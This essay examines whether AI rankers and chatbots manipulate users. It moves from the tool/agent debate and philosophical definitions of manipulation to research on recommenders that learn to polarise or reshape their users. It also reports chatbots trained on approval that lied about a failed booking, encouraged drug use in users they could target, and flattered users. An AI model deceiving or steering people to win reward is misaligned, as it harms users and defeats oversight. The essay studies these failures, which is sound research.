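A participant in the LessWrong thread on tools and agents suggested a different remedy. The program would predict what would happen if it handed over a blank sheet of paper, and add a warning if its real answer was likely to change the result much. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' idea of asking what would happen if the AI had no effect. It works well for the hospital, where staff would see "90%", give the extra care and save most of the patients, although the prediction would turn out wrong. On the river road, however, the program would predict an empty road and drivers would find a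 queue. The remedy helps when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but fails when they need to know what everybody else will do after getting the same advice.

### How far the replies succeed

Karnofsky's defenders can accept most of this and still deny that it applies to tools. In the thread where Viliam_Bur described the dying patient, another participant replied that Viliam_Bur's machine still worked like an agent. A tool, he said, would find its answer in one step and present it in another, and wouldn't choose the presentation to make the answer come true. He thought somebody would have to program the harmful behaviour specifically. He admitted, though, that the more specific he got about what counted as a tool, the less confident he was that nearly all powerful AIs would be tools.

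A fixed display rule is a good reply to the idea that any useful report requires a motive. Yudkowsky is right that something must select the report, but the selection rule doesn't have to mention the reader. Suppose treatment A's score of 10 consists of +13 for its cure rate, −1.5 for its price, −1 for recovery time and −0.5 for the side effect. A rule could display the three largest contributions without depending on what patients will believe or do.

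The rule also happens to leave out the side effect. Patients would see much the same screen as before and might be misled just as much, so the reply removes the motive but not the steering. The fixed rule would still be easier to correct. If a regulator ordered the hospital to list every side effect, one small change to the rule would solve the problem. A program that selects screens by their average result would respond to the same order by searching for the next best way to get patients to choose A, perhaps with small print or a reassuring phrase.

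The reply is less convincing for long and unfamiliar plans. A fixed rule can't ensure that anyone understands a plan with a thousand steps, so developers would want to test whether users do. If they keep whichever rule leaves users best informed, they are again scoring reports by what people believe, except that the selection now happens in training instead of in the finished program.

Other defenders rely on transparency. A commenter under *Tools versus agents* thought Karnofsky imagined a tool less powerful than Armstrong's and open to inspection. Many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form that people could read, and less powerful AIs could help monitor more powerful ones. Another participant pointed to spam filters, whose workings engineers understand even though nobody reads all the numbers inside. But a third responded that most available methods were already harder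 to interpret than a simple spam filter.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had much the same disagreement in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. Karnofsky tried to make his idea precise by describing a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI combines the predictions of a huge number of programs about its next input, and that nobody could say which part of them represents a patient or a tumour, so there would be nothing to put in a report. Karnofsky answered that engineers often make alien calculations understandable, as they did with Google Maps. They also disagreed about the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Yudkowsky thought its blend of 107 algorithms would make its predictions very hard to explain, while Karnofsky suspected its developers had good interfaces for seeing why it recommended what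 it did. Neither offered evidence about how those developers had worked.

Transparency helps with the two treatments, because a patient who can open the full list of contributions will find the −0.5 for the side effect. It helps very little with Deep Blue, because a printout of the whole tree of moves is no use to anyone, and shortening the tree means selecting what to show. Transparency is more promising as a way to check the selection rule than as a way to check the plan. An inspector can find out whether the display step uses a prediction of the reader's reaction without following billions of chess moves. In hand-written software, they can do this by reading the code. In a large neural network, one set of learned numbers may produce both the advice and its wording, so there may be no separate display step to inspect.

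## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Karnofsky and his critics argue about whether a ranker has a motive to mislead. On the third view, their dispute is irrelevant because a ranker can manipulate its users without a motive. Whether this view is right depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers define it in several ways.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever produces more of some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on a screen that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could say that the algorithm manipulates because manipulation requires no state of mind, or that it can't manipulate because a state of mind is required. According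 to the entry, many readers will probably dislike both answers. It also lists some compromises: software might manipulate only in a looser sense, a lack of concern about how an influence works might be enough for manipulation, or the manipulation might trace back to a careless designer.

### Three definitions from philosophy

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their decision. The weaknesses can be common biases, such as following the crowd, or personal ones, such as being desperate for money.

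One of their examples is similar to a ranking. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because the placement relies on a bias and is supposed to work without diners noticing. They don't think a nutrition label is manipulative, since it helps diners think about what they are choosing. They add that the placement might still be justified if the benefit is large enough.

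Covertness remains a popular criterion for manipulation in research on AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. But Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. His example is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision anyway.

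Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it disappears when the target notices it. A car salesman who plays on his customers' pride would then manipulate only those who didn't notice, although he did the same thing to all of them. Susser and colleagues can reply that he tried to manipulate the others and failed. This reply seems fair for the salesman but works less well for Zaire, because the adverts succeed even though she understands them.

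Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, or further short than they already do. In his account, a belief should be true, and people should attend to it only when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. An emotion should fit the situation and draw attention to whatever is most important in it.

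The ideal of relevance helps in thinking about displays because it explains how true statements can be manipulative. For Noggle, manipulation includes drawing attention to red herrings, flooding people with irrelevant information and deliberately omitting relevant information. A shop that buried a heater's poor safety record under forty true facts about its colour and cable length would be manipulating its customers, provided it did so on purpose.

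Philosophers who define manipulation in this way disagree about whose ideals count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some go by what the influencer regards as a fault, as Noggle did in 1996, while others go by what is actually a fault. The difference matters when an operator sincerely but wrongly believes that its own product is the best. On Noggle's version, the operator does not manipulate shoppers by telling them so, even if they end up with a false belief.

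Klenk's own definition requires less. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. The test is whether they would have chosen the method even if it revealed no such reasons. Klenk discusses reminders from the meditation app Headspace. A reminder chosen because it shows users why they might want to meditate is not manipulative, but the same reminder would be if it were chosen to increase use of the app whether or not it showed them this.

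He first called this "careless" influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference instead, because "careless" made readers think of lazy people, but a manipulator may plan very carefully. The indifference is only to the other person's reasons.

A manipulator may not be aware of what they are doing. The encyclopedia discusses the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and this seems to be why she gives them, although she never consciously intends it. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then a lack of awareness doesn't by itself rule out manipulation by software. But Joan does have a motive, even if she can't see it. All three definitions, including Klenk's, require some aim to influence people, so none of them supports the third view in its strongest form.

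### How software could intend something

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats incentives and intent as separate features. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it gets in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's output to its score. For a planner that earns points when drivers accept its advice, one path runs from the wording on the screen to the driver's beliefs, then to acceptance, then to the score. The planner therefore has an incentive to influence the driver's beliefs.

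A system with an incentive to manipulate its users might not act on it, since it may have had too little data or training to discover which words work. The paper uses intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't imply that the software is conscious, and the paper holds that designers remain responsible for what they build.

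There is no agreed way to measure intent in this sense, but one promising test is to change the effect and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose a route planner tries out three phrases (the percentages are invented):

| Phrase beside the route | Drivers who accept, first month | Drivers who accept, second month |
|---|---|---|
| "2 minutes faster" | 55% | 55% |
| "Recommended" | 62% | 62% |
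| "Most drivers choose this" | 71% | 50% |

In the first month, the planner settles on the third phrase. Drivers then get tired of hearing about other drivers, and it switches to "Recommended". The planner changes its phrase when the effect on drivers changes, which suggests that it used the third phrase because of its effect. Google's sample code, by contrast, would keep drawing alternative routes in pale blue however drivers responded.

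A feed trained on clicks is harder to classify. If readers stopped clicking on angry headlines, the finished model would still put them at the top until the operator retrained it on the new clicks. So the model fails the test on its own but passes it when combined with its training process. It seems sensible to include the training process if the operator retrains the model every day. The case is less clear if the operator never retrains it, because training selected its rankings for their effect on readers, but nothing would correct them if that effect disappeared.

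Other tests depend on the system's internal workings. The paper describes one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner under which, roughly, a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and objective. Another test, by Hal Ashton, draws on criminal law and requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it.

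These tests can disagree about what a system intends, even when they agree that it intends something. Suppose "Most drivers choose this" is true only at rush hour, but drivers assume it is true all day. On any of these tests, the planner intends drivers to accept the route, but it is less clear whether it intends to mislead them. If somebody corrected the misunderstanding, fewer drivers would accept and the planner would drop the phrase, so the phrase's success depends on misleading people. But the planner predicts only whether drivers will accept, not what they believe. It therefore doesn't foresee the misunderstanding, so by Ashton's test it doesn't intend it.

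Intention matters most for Noggle's definition, which requires an attempt to cause a fault, not merely to get a result. It matters less for Klenk's, because a planner that selects phrases only by whether users accept them does so regardless of whether the phrases reveal reasons.

Changing the effect is the more practical test for an outside inspector because it requires an experiment, or a period when users' habits changed, but no access to the system's predictions. The other two tests usually require a known objective and a readable model of the world, and many learned systems have no easily readable model. The same test can be applied to people. If a shop would stop listing its own product first when that position sold no extra units, it presumably lists the product there to sell more.

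### Four rankers under each definition

Here are four invented cases:

- A programmer draws a map's alternative routes in a faint line because it looks tidy. Drivers take the faint line to mean that the road is slow.
- A news feed learns from clicks and puts angry headlines first. The operator wanted clicks and never thought about anger.
- A shop puts its own kettle at the top of the results. It knows that customers will take the top place as a sign of quality.
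- A route planner tests phrases and keeps the one that most drivers accept.

| Case | Intentional, hidden and exploits a weakness | Attempt to cause a fault | Indifferent to the person's reasons | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint line on the map | No, nobody aimed to influence drivers | No | No, nobody aimed to influence drivers | No incentive or intent; covert; slight harm |
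| Feed trained on clicks | Doubtful, unless the operator learns how it works and keeps it for that reason | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if the operator wants clicks regardless of readers' reasons | Incentive; intent if training counts; often covert; harm varies |
| Shop's own kettle first | Yes, if customers can't easily tell why it is first | Yes, if the shop thinks the kettle doesn't deserve the place | Yes, if it would be first regardless of customers' reasons | The shop has the incentive and intent; covert without a label; harmful if the kettle is worse |
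| Wording chosen for acceptance | Yes, if the phrase exploits a bias and selection counts as intention | Only if selection counts as an attempt to mislead | Yes | Incentive and intent to win acceptance; often covert; harm depends on the route |

The map is not manipulative on any of the three philosophical definitions, although it may send drivers down the wrong road every day. The same map could be manipulative on all three if the owner of a toll motorway had paid for the faint line. This distinction seems right for deciding whom to blame, but it is much less helpful to a driver, who can't tell the two maps apart and loses ten minutes with either.

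The kettle example is the hardest case for anyone reassured by Karnofsky's argument. The shop could put its kettle first with a single line of code. That program would fit his description of a tool and have no reason to trick anyone, but the shop would have a reason, and its customers would still see a misleading list.

The definitions give different answers about the click-trained feed because nobody chose the angry headlines. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers it plausible that real recommenders have learned to promote angry posts and clickbait, though network effects and demand could also explain part of their spread. Before anyone complains, the feed's operator might honestly say that it only wanted to show people what they liked. If it later reads a report on how the headlines work and leaves the system alone because profits are good, it looks much more like the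 shop. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that even a person can manipulate without a deliberate plan, by aiming to get what they want from others while being reckless about the method.

Klenk suggests that the problem could be more general. He writes that most AI systems can't grasp causes, let alone the relation between a reason and an action, so there may be an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulating them. His source is a 2018 book, and current language models can at least state reasons. But a fluent explanation doesn't show whether a model chose its words because they reveal reasons.

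### Whether every display would become manipulative

If manipulation requires no intention, its definition has to exclude some kinds of influence on other grounds, since every display influences people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more. The software has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless if it didn't. If a definition counts all such influence as manipulation, we can't use it to identify which software to worry about.

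Keeping some other conditions solves part of this problem. The notice about a closed bridge changes where people drive, but they can see it, and it gives them a good reason to turn around. The maths software is harmless, and a student can agree to use it. But even a fairly strict definition without intent has strange results. The paper describes one that requires an influence to be covert, harmful and favoured by the system's incentives. Under this definition, a system that tries actions at random might do something that counts as manipulation once, by chance, and never repeat it. The paper argues that this definition is too lax, because the behaviour seems accidental.

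Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests starting more narrowly, by considering only influence that is not accidental. This excludes the faint line on the map but keeps the planner's wording and, if we count selection by training, the feed's headlines. This is probably the best reply to the objection. In a sense it does bring intention back under another name, as a critic could say, but it requires only that something selected the display for its effect, not that anyone wanted that effect or knew about it.

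Some defenders of nudges (small changes in presentation meant to improve people's choices) argue that deliberately choosing an arrangement isn't manipulative, because every arrangement influences people. A doctor has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway train on which passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview still does wrong if he deliberately bumps a rival out of the door. Similarly, some route has to be on top of the map, but this doesn't entitle an operator to pick the one that exploits drivers most profitably.

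Even deliberate influence may be welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes asking what people want their preferences to be. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe feed that gradually changed his taste would help him, but the same change might annoy someone who was happy avoiding mushrooms. An analysis of what caused the change can't distinguish these two people. Ashton and Franklin would have recommenders warn users about likely changes in advance, much as film ratings warn about violence. They admit that a recommender might get round this by first changing which preferences people want to have.

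Klenk accepts that his definition covers a lot, including much ordinary selling, since sellers often don't care whether a pitch reveals the buyer's reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that parents routinely manipulate small children. This is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful for criticism. Most people who accuse a website of manipulation mean that it did something objectionable, and on Klenk's definition they would still have to show that.

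### Objective and effect in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation but doesn't define manipulation in general. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator doesn't have to prove that anybody intended the distortion.

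The word "purposefully" brings back some requirement of intention, because it describes the technique. A company could argue that its system distorted behaviour but that nobody designed it to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, proposed reading the word in terms of incentives, intent and covertness, using "intent" in a thin sense that can apply to software. On this reading, a system that systematically plans how its output affects an objective could be purposefully manipulative even if no engineer intended it to be, but a chance effect would not count.

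The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, take a similar position. They cover techniques that are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy or that objectively aim to do so, and they recognise that a system may learn to manipulate without its provider intending it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban.

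The article does not cover every display, mainly because of its other conditions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Act's recitals, this harm need not be intended.

None of the four invented cases clearly meets these conditions. The faint line on the map involves no purposeful technique, and the wrong kettle or a slower drive is hardly significant harm. The feed could come closer if it learned to show extreme diets to teenagers who click on them. The planner's wording might qualify if it were used to sell high-interest loans instead of routes. In either case, a regulator relying on the effect would need evidence of what people would have decided had they seen a different screen.

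## How training can reward a ranker for changing its users

The invented feed that learned from clicks put angry headlines first because its readers already clicked on them. Training can also favour a list because it changes readers so that they click more, even if nobody at the company wanted to change them. When such lists score higher on the training objective, the ranker has an **incentive to change users**.

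### Clicks now and clicks in total

As an invented example, suppose a feed shows a user one kind of content in each of two periods. Mixed content gets an average of 0.5 clicks each time. Provocative content gets only 0.4 at first, because the user finds it off-putting, but it changes the user's taste and gets 0.8 afterwards.

| Content shown | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
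| Mixed, then mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mixed, then provocative | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Provocative, then provocative | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A ranker trained on immediate clicks shows mixed content first, and since the user's taste stays the same, it shows mixed content again. A ranker trained on total clicks shows provocative content twice, which gets 0.1 fewer clicks in the first period but 0.3 more in the second. If later clicks count for a fraction *w* of immediate ones, provocative content still has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.8*w* is more than 0.5 + 0.5*w*, or when *w* is above one third. Over ten periods with no such discount, the totals would be 7.6 clicks for provocative content and 5.0 for mixed content.

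The ranker can learn this from records of what users saw and clicked, without a theory of the user's mind. It can do so through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. One common method, Q-learning, gives each option a value equal to its immediate reward plus the best reward that can follow. For a new user, mixed content would get a value of 1.0 and provocative content 1.2.

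The finished ranker could then follow Karnofsky's two steps exactly, by finding the highest-scoring option and reporting it. But training has included the first screen's effect on the user in the score of 1.2. An inspector who read only the ranking code would see an ordinary sort and might miss the incentive.

Recommenders of this kind are in use. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that YouTube and Meta have led some of the work on them, and that the method has significantly improved performance.

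### A simulated feed that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating its users' opinions to increase their long-term engagement. Its causal diagram has two kinds of path from a recommendation to the reward. One runs through recorded clicks, as the designers intended, and the other through the user's hidden interests, which the recommendation may change and which affect later clicks.

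The designers can't remove the second path by leaving users' interests out of the system's records. In an example from the paper, two students, Alice and Bob, each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

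Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if changing users' interests would raise the reward. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. This is close to the test for intention that changes an effect and checks whether the behaviour also changes. The comparison is easy to run in a simulation but hard to run on the public.

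Their simulated feed shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users range from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. Research on social media inspired this rule, but the researchers say they simplified it greatly.

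The feed, trained by Q-learning, learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, but with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarise. The feed applied the same three phases to left-wing and right-wing users who hadn't appeared in training.

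The polarising strategy earned little more reward than a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. An operator could therefore have avoided polarising anyone with almost no loss of reward, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy because the reward did not penalise it.

The researchers wrote the rule that made polarisation increase the ranker's reward, so the simulation doesn't show whether real readers respond this way. Testing that would take field experiments. The simulation does show that this kind of training learns to polarise readers when doing so increases the reward. However, the researchers used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. The deep-learning versions common in industry have no such guarantee and might miss that strategy.

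### How an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive

Training on immediate clicks can fail to stop a ranker from changing its users, even though it gives the ranker no credit for what a changed user does later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show how in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, where "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones.

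They call an incentive revealed if the learner would learn the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. In the two-period example, a ranker could reach the total of 1.2, but one trained on immediate clicks is never rewarded for that total.

To test when such incentives come to light, Krueger and colleagues built a tiny game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

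| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more in the next. A steady defector gets −0.5 per round and a steady cooperator gets 0. The researchers trained the learner on the current reward only, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, despite its name. Like the provocative content, it lowers the current reward and raises a later one.

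The short-sighted learner almost always defected when it was trained on its own by a standard method. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loop compares learners by their latest reward. A learner that has been cooperating scores higher because of its own earlier cooperation, so it gets copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although the reward was unchanged and each learner still trained only on the current round.

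This happened even when the loop made its comparison after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with a good starting position. Q-learning can wrongly treat this correlation as causal even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning trained only on immediate rewards, the learner went on cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, so a short-sighted objective does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

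The researchers also simulated a small news service in which users return more often if the top article interests them, and seeing a topic at the top increases their interest in it. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but they also caused faster changes in who used the service and what those users liked. Compared at the same accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop had changed users more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below, perhaps because only a fairly good predictor can benefit from the incentive. Users in the simulation change whatever the training method, so the result concerns how much the outer loop adds to that change.

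A person can act as the outer loop. Suppose an operator tests two versions of a feed on separate groups for a month. Both versions train on immediate clicks, but a small difference in settings leads one to show more provocative content. In the two-period example, that version would get 1.2 clicks per user, compared with 1.0 for the other, and the operator would keep it. If this happens every month, the operator is selecting feeds that change their users, even though each feed trains only on the next click. The training rule that Bengio and colleagues propose would forbid this.

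Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner, so a cooperator gains no advantage when the outer loop compares learners. For a feed, this would mean rotating versions of the ranker among groups of users, so that no version kept the users it had changed. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, except in some small populations, where it stayed as high as 20%. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news service.

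Context swapping is meant to remove a ranker's incentive to change its users, not to forbid it from changing them. A ranker without that incentive may still change its users by accident. But a ranker rewarded for keeping its users the same has an incentive to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. If a reader came to support a new railway after reading a well-argued article, a ranker with no incentive to change its users would learn that the reader now likes railway news. A ranker rewarded for preventing change would have scored better by hiding the article. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive because they don't want to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

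### Penalising some changes and allowing others

Carroll and colleagues propose that the operator predict how a recommender would change people and penalise only the changes that look suspicious. Their model represents a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*. The item's value to the user is *u* · *x*, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The more a user values an item, the more likely they are to choose it. Their preferences then shift depending on their state of mind and what the recommender shows.

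The operator can't observe users' preferences, but it has logs of what they saw and chose. It uses these logs to train a model that estimates a user's current preferences and predicts their next choice from that estimate. The operator can then simulate how users' tastes would change under a new recommender before any real user sees it.

The harder part is to decide which changes are acceptable. The researchers name a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat anything far from these as a warning sign. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is whatever change would occur if the user saw random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Each item that a user chooses then gets the score

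*u*(now) · *x* + *u*(initial) · *x* + *u*(random) · *x*,

so an item counts for more if the user would also have valued it without the recommender's influence. The last two terms can have other weights, but the experiments weight all three equally.

In the two-period example, provocative content scores 0.4 in each period under the user's original taste. If random recommendations would have left that taste unchanged, provocative content totals 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.8 and mixed content totals 3.0, so the ranker now chooses mixed content. But the margin is small. The two would tie if the changed user clicked on provocative content every time in the second period.

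Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. The simulation made people with certain other tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards them. The results over ten steps were as follows, with each column valuing the same choices by different preferences:

| What the recommender trained on | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
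|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training on long-term engagement produced the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing had roughly zero value by the tastes they started with. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts.

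The penalty cut engagement by about 30%, to below what the short-sighted recommender achieved. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would certainly notice it. The penalised recommender's good scores in the other two columns are also less impressive than they look, because it was trained on those same scores.

A real operator would have only an estimate of its users' preferences. When the researchers used an estimated model to train and judge recommenders, the penalised one still scored higher, but the unpenalised one got a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. An operator could therefore choose the better of two recommenders and still badly underestimate how far the worse one would move people.

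The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### When users are glad to have changed

The numbers in the two-period example could also describe a music service. Jazz earns 0.4 plays at first and 0.8 once the listener has learned to enjoy it, while a mix of familiar songs earns 0.5 each time. A ranker trained on total plays would introduce the listener to jazz, and many listeners would be grateful. A short-sighted ranker would keep choosing the familiar songs. So would a ranker trained with the penalty, because jazz would score 2.8 and the familiar songs 3.0, the same result as for provocative content.

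In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally by letting the reward for an event depend on the person's state of mind. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the reward for showing him one is −100. But seeing it also turns him into a believer, and the reward for each one after that is 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction in each round will convert him if there are more than two rounds.

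Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a believer, a system following the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each rule either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may often do nothing. The researchers also point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to tell which changes are harmful.

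Ashton and Franklin raise a related objection to the penalty. They find penalising the wrong kind of change promising, but they are not satisfied with random recommendations as the standard for natural change. They propose asking people which preferences they want to have, which could distinguish the jazz listener from Bob. They add that a recommender could show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could reply that these were not really their taste.

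Whether users approve of a change can also depend on when they are asked. Bob would object to becoming a believer before the change but would probably approve afterwards. The jazz listener might be indifferent beforehand and delighted later. That users change for good reasons is a strong argument against forbidding rankers to change anyone, but it doesn't justify training on total clicks, because total clicks don't show whether a user was led to jazz or to conspiracy theories.

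### Assistants trained on approval

A chatbot usually displays one reply, but its training often involves a ranking. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, a second program called a reward model scores them by how much people would approve of them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward models usually learn from paid raters' judgments, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have also become interested in using ordinary users' reactions, which are free and plentiful.

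A short horizon protects a chatbot's users less than it protects a feed's users. The provocative content in the feed could gain clicks only after first losing some, but a flattering or false reply can win approval immediately. Training a chatbot only on the user's next reaction may therefore be enough to reward it for misleading them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who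 wanted that encouragement. In political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible, which seems to make them too easy to recognise, but the researchers report the same result without that hint. The trained models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

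The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

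These conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. The researchers also call one of their settings unrealistic, because it assumes that users who take harmful advice have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The results depend on at least a few real people rewarding harmful replies as the simulated ones did, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the study.

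### Results from deployed chatbots

Meta has trained versions of its chatbot on predicted user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained versions of the chatbot on this prediction and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

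The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often use a heart to end a conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's offline tests of the versions trained on hearts, although its introduction says the chatbot kept its helpfulness and safety. Training for hearts conflicts with these goals partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

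Unlike the simulations, this experiment involved real users, and it shows that training can adapt a chatbot's manner to win approval. But it measured only users' reactions, so it is unknown whether the cheerful version changed what anyone thought or wanted.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later because of a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

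The ratings were therefore only one suspected cause, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates their effect. OpenAI reports that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but that it released the model largely because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI thus used users' approval both as a reward in training and as a test for release, and the second use was unlikely to correct a fault in the first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

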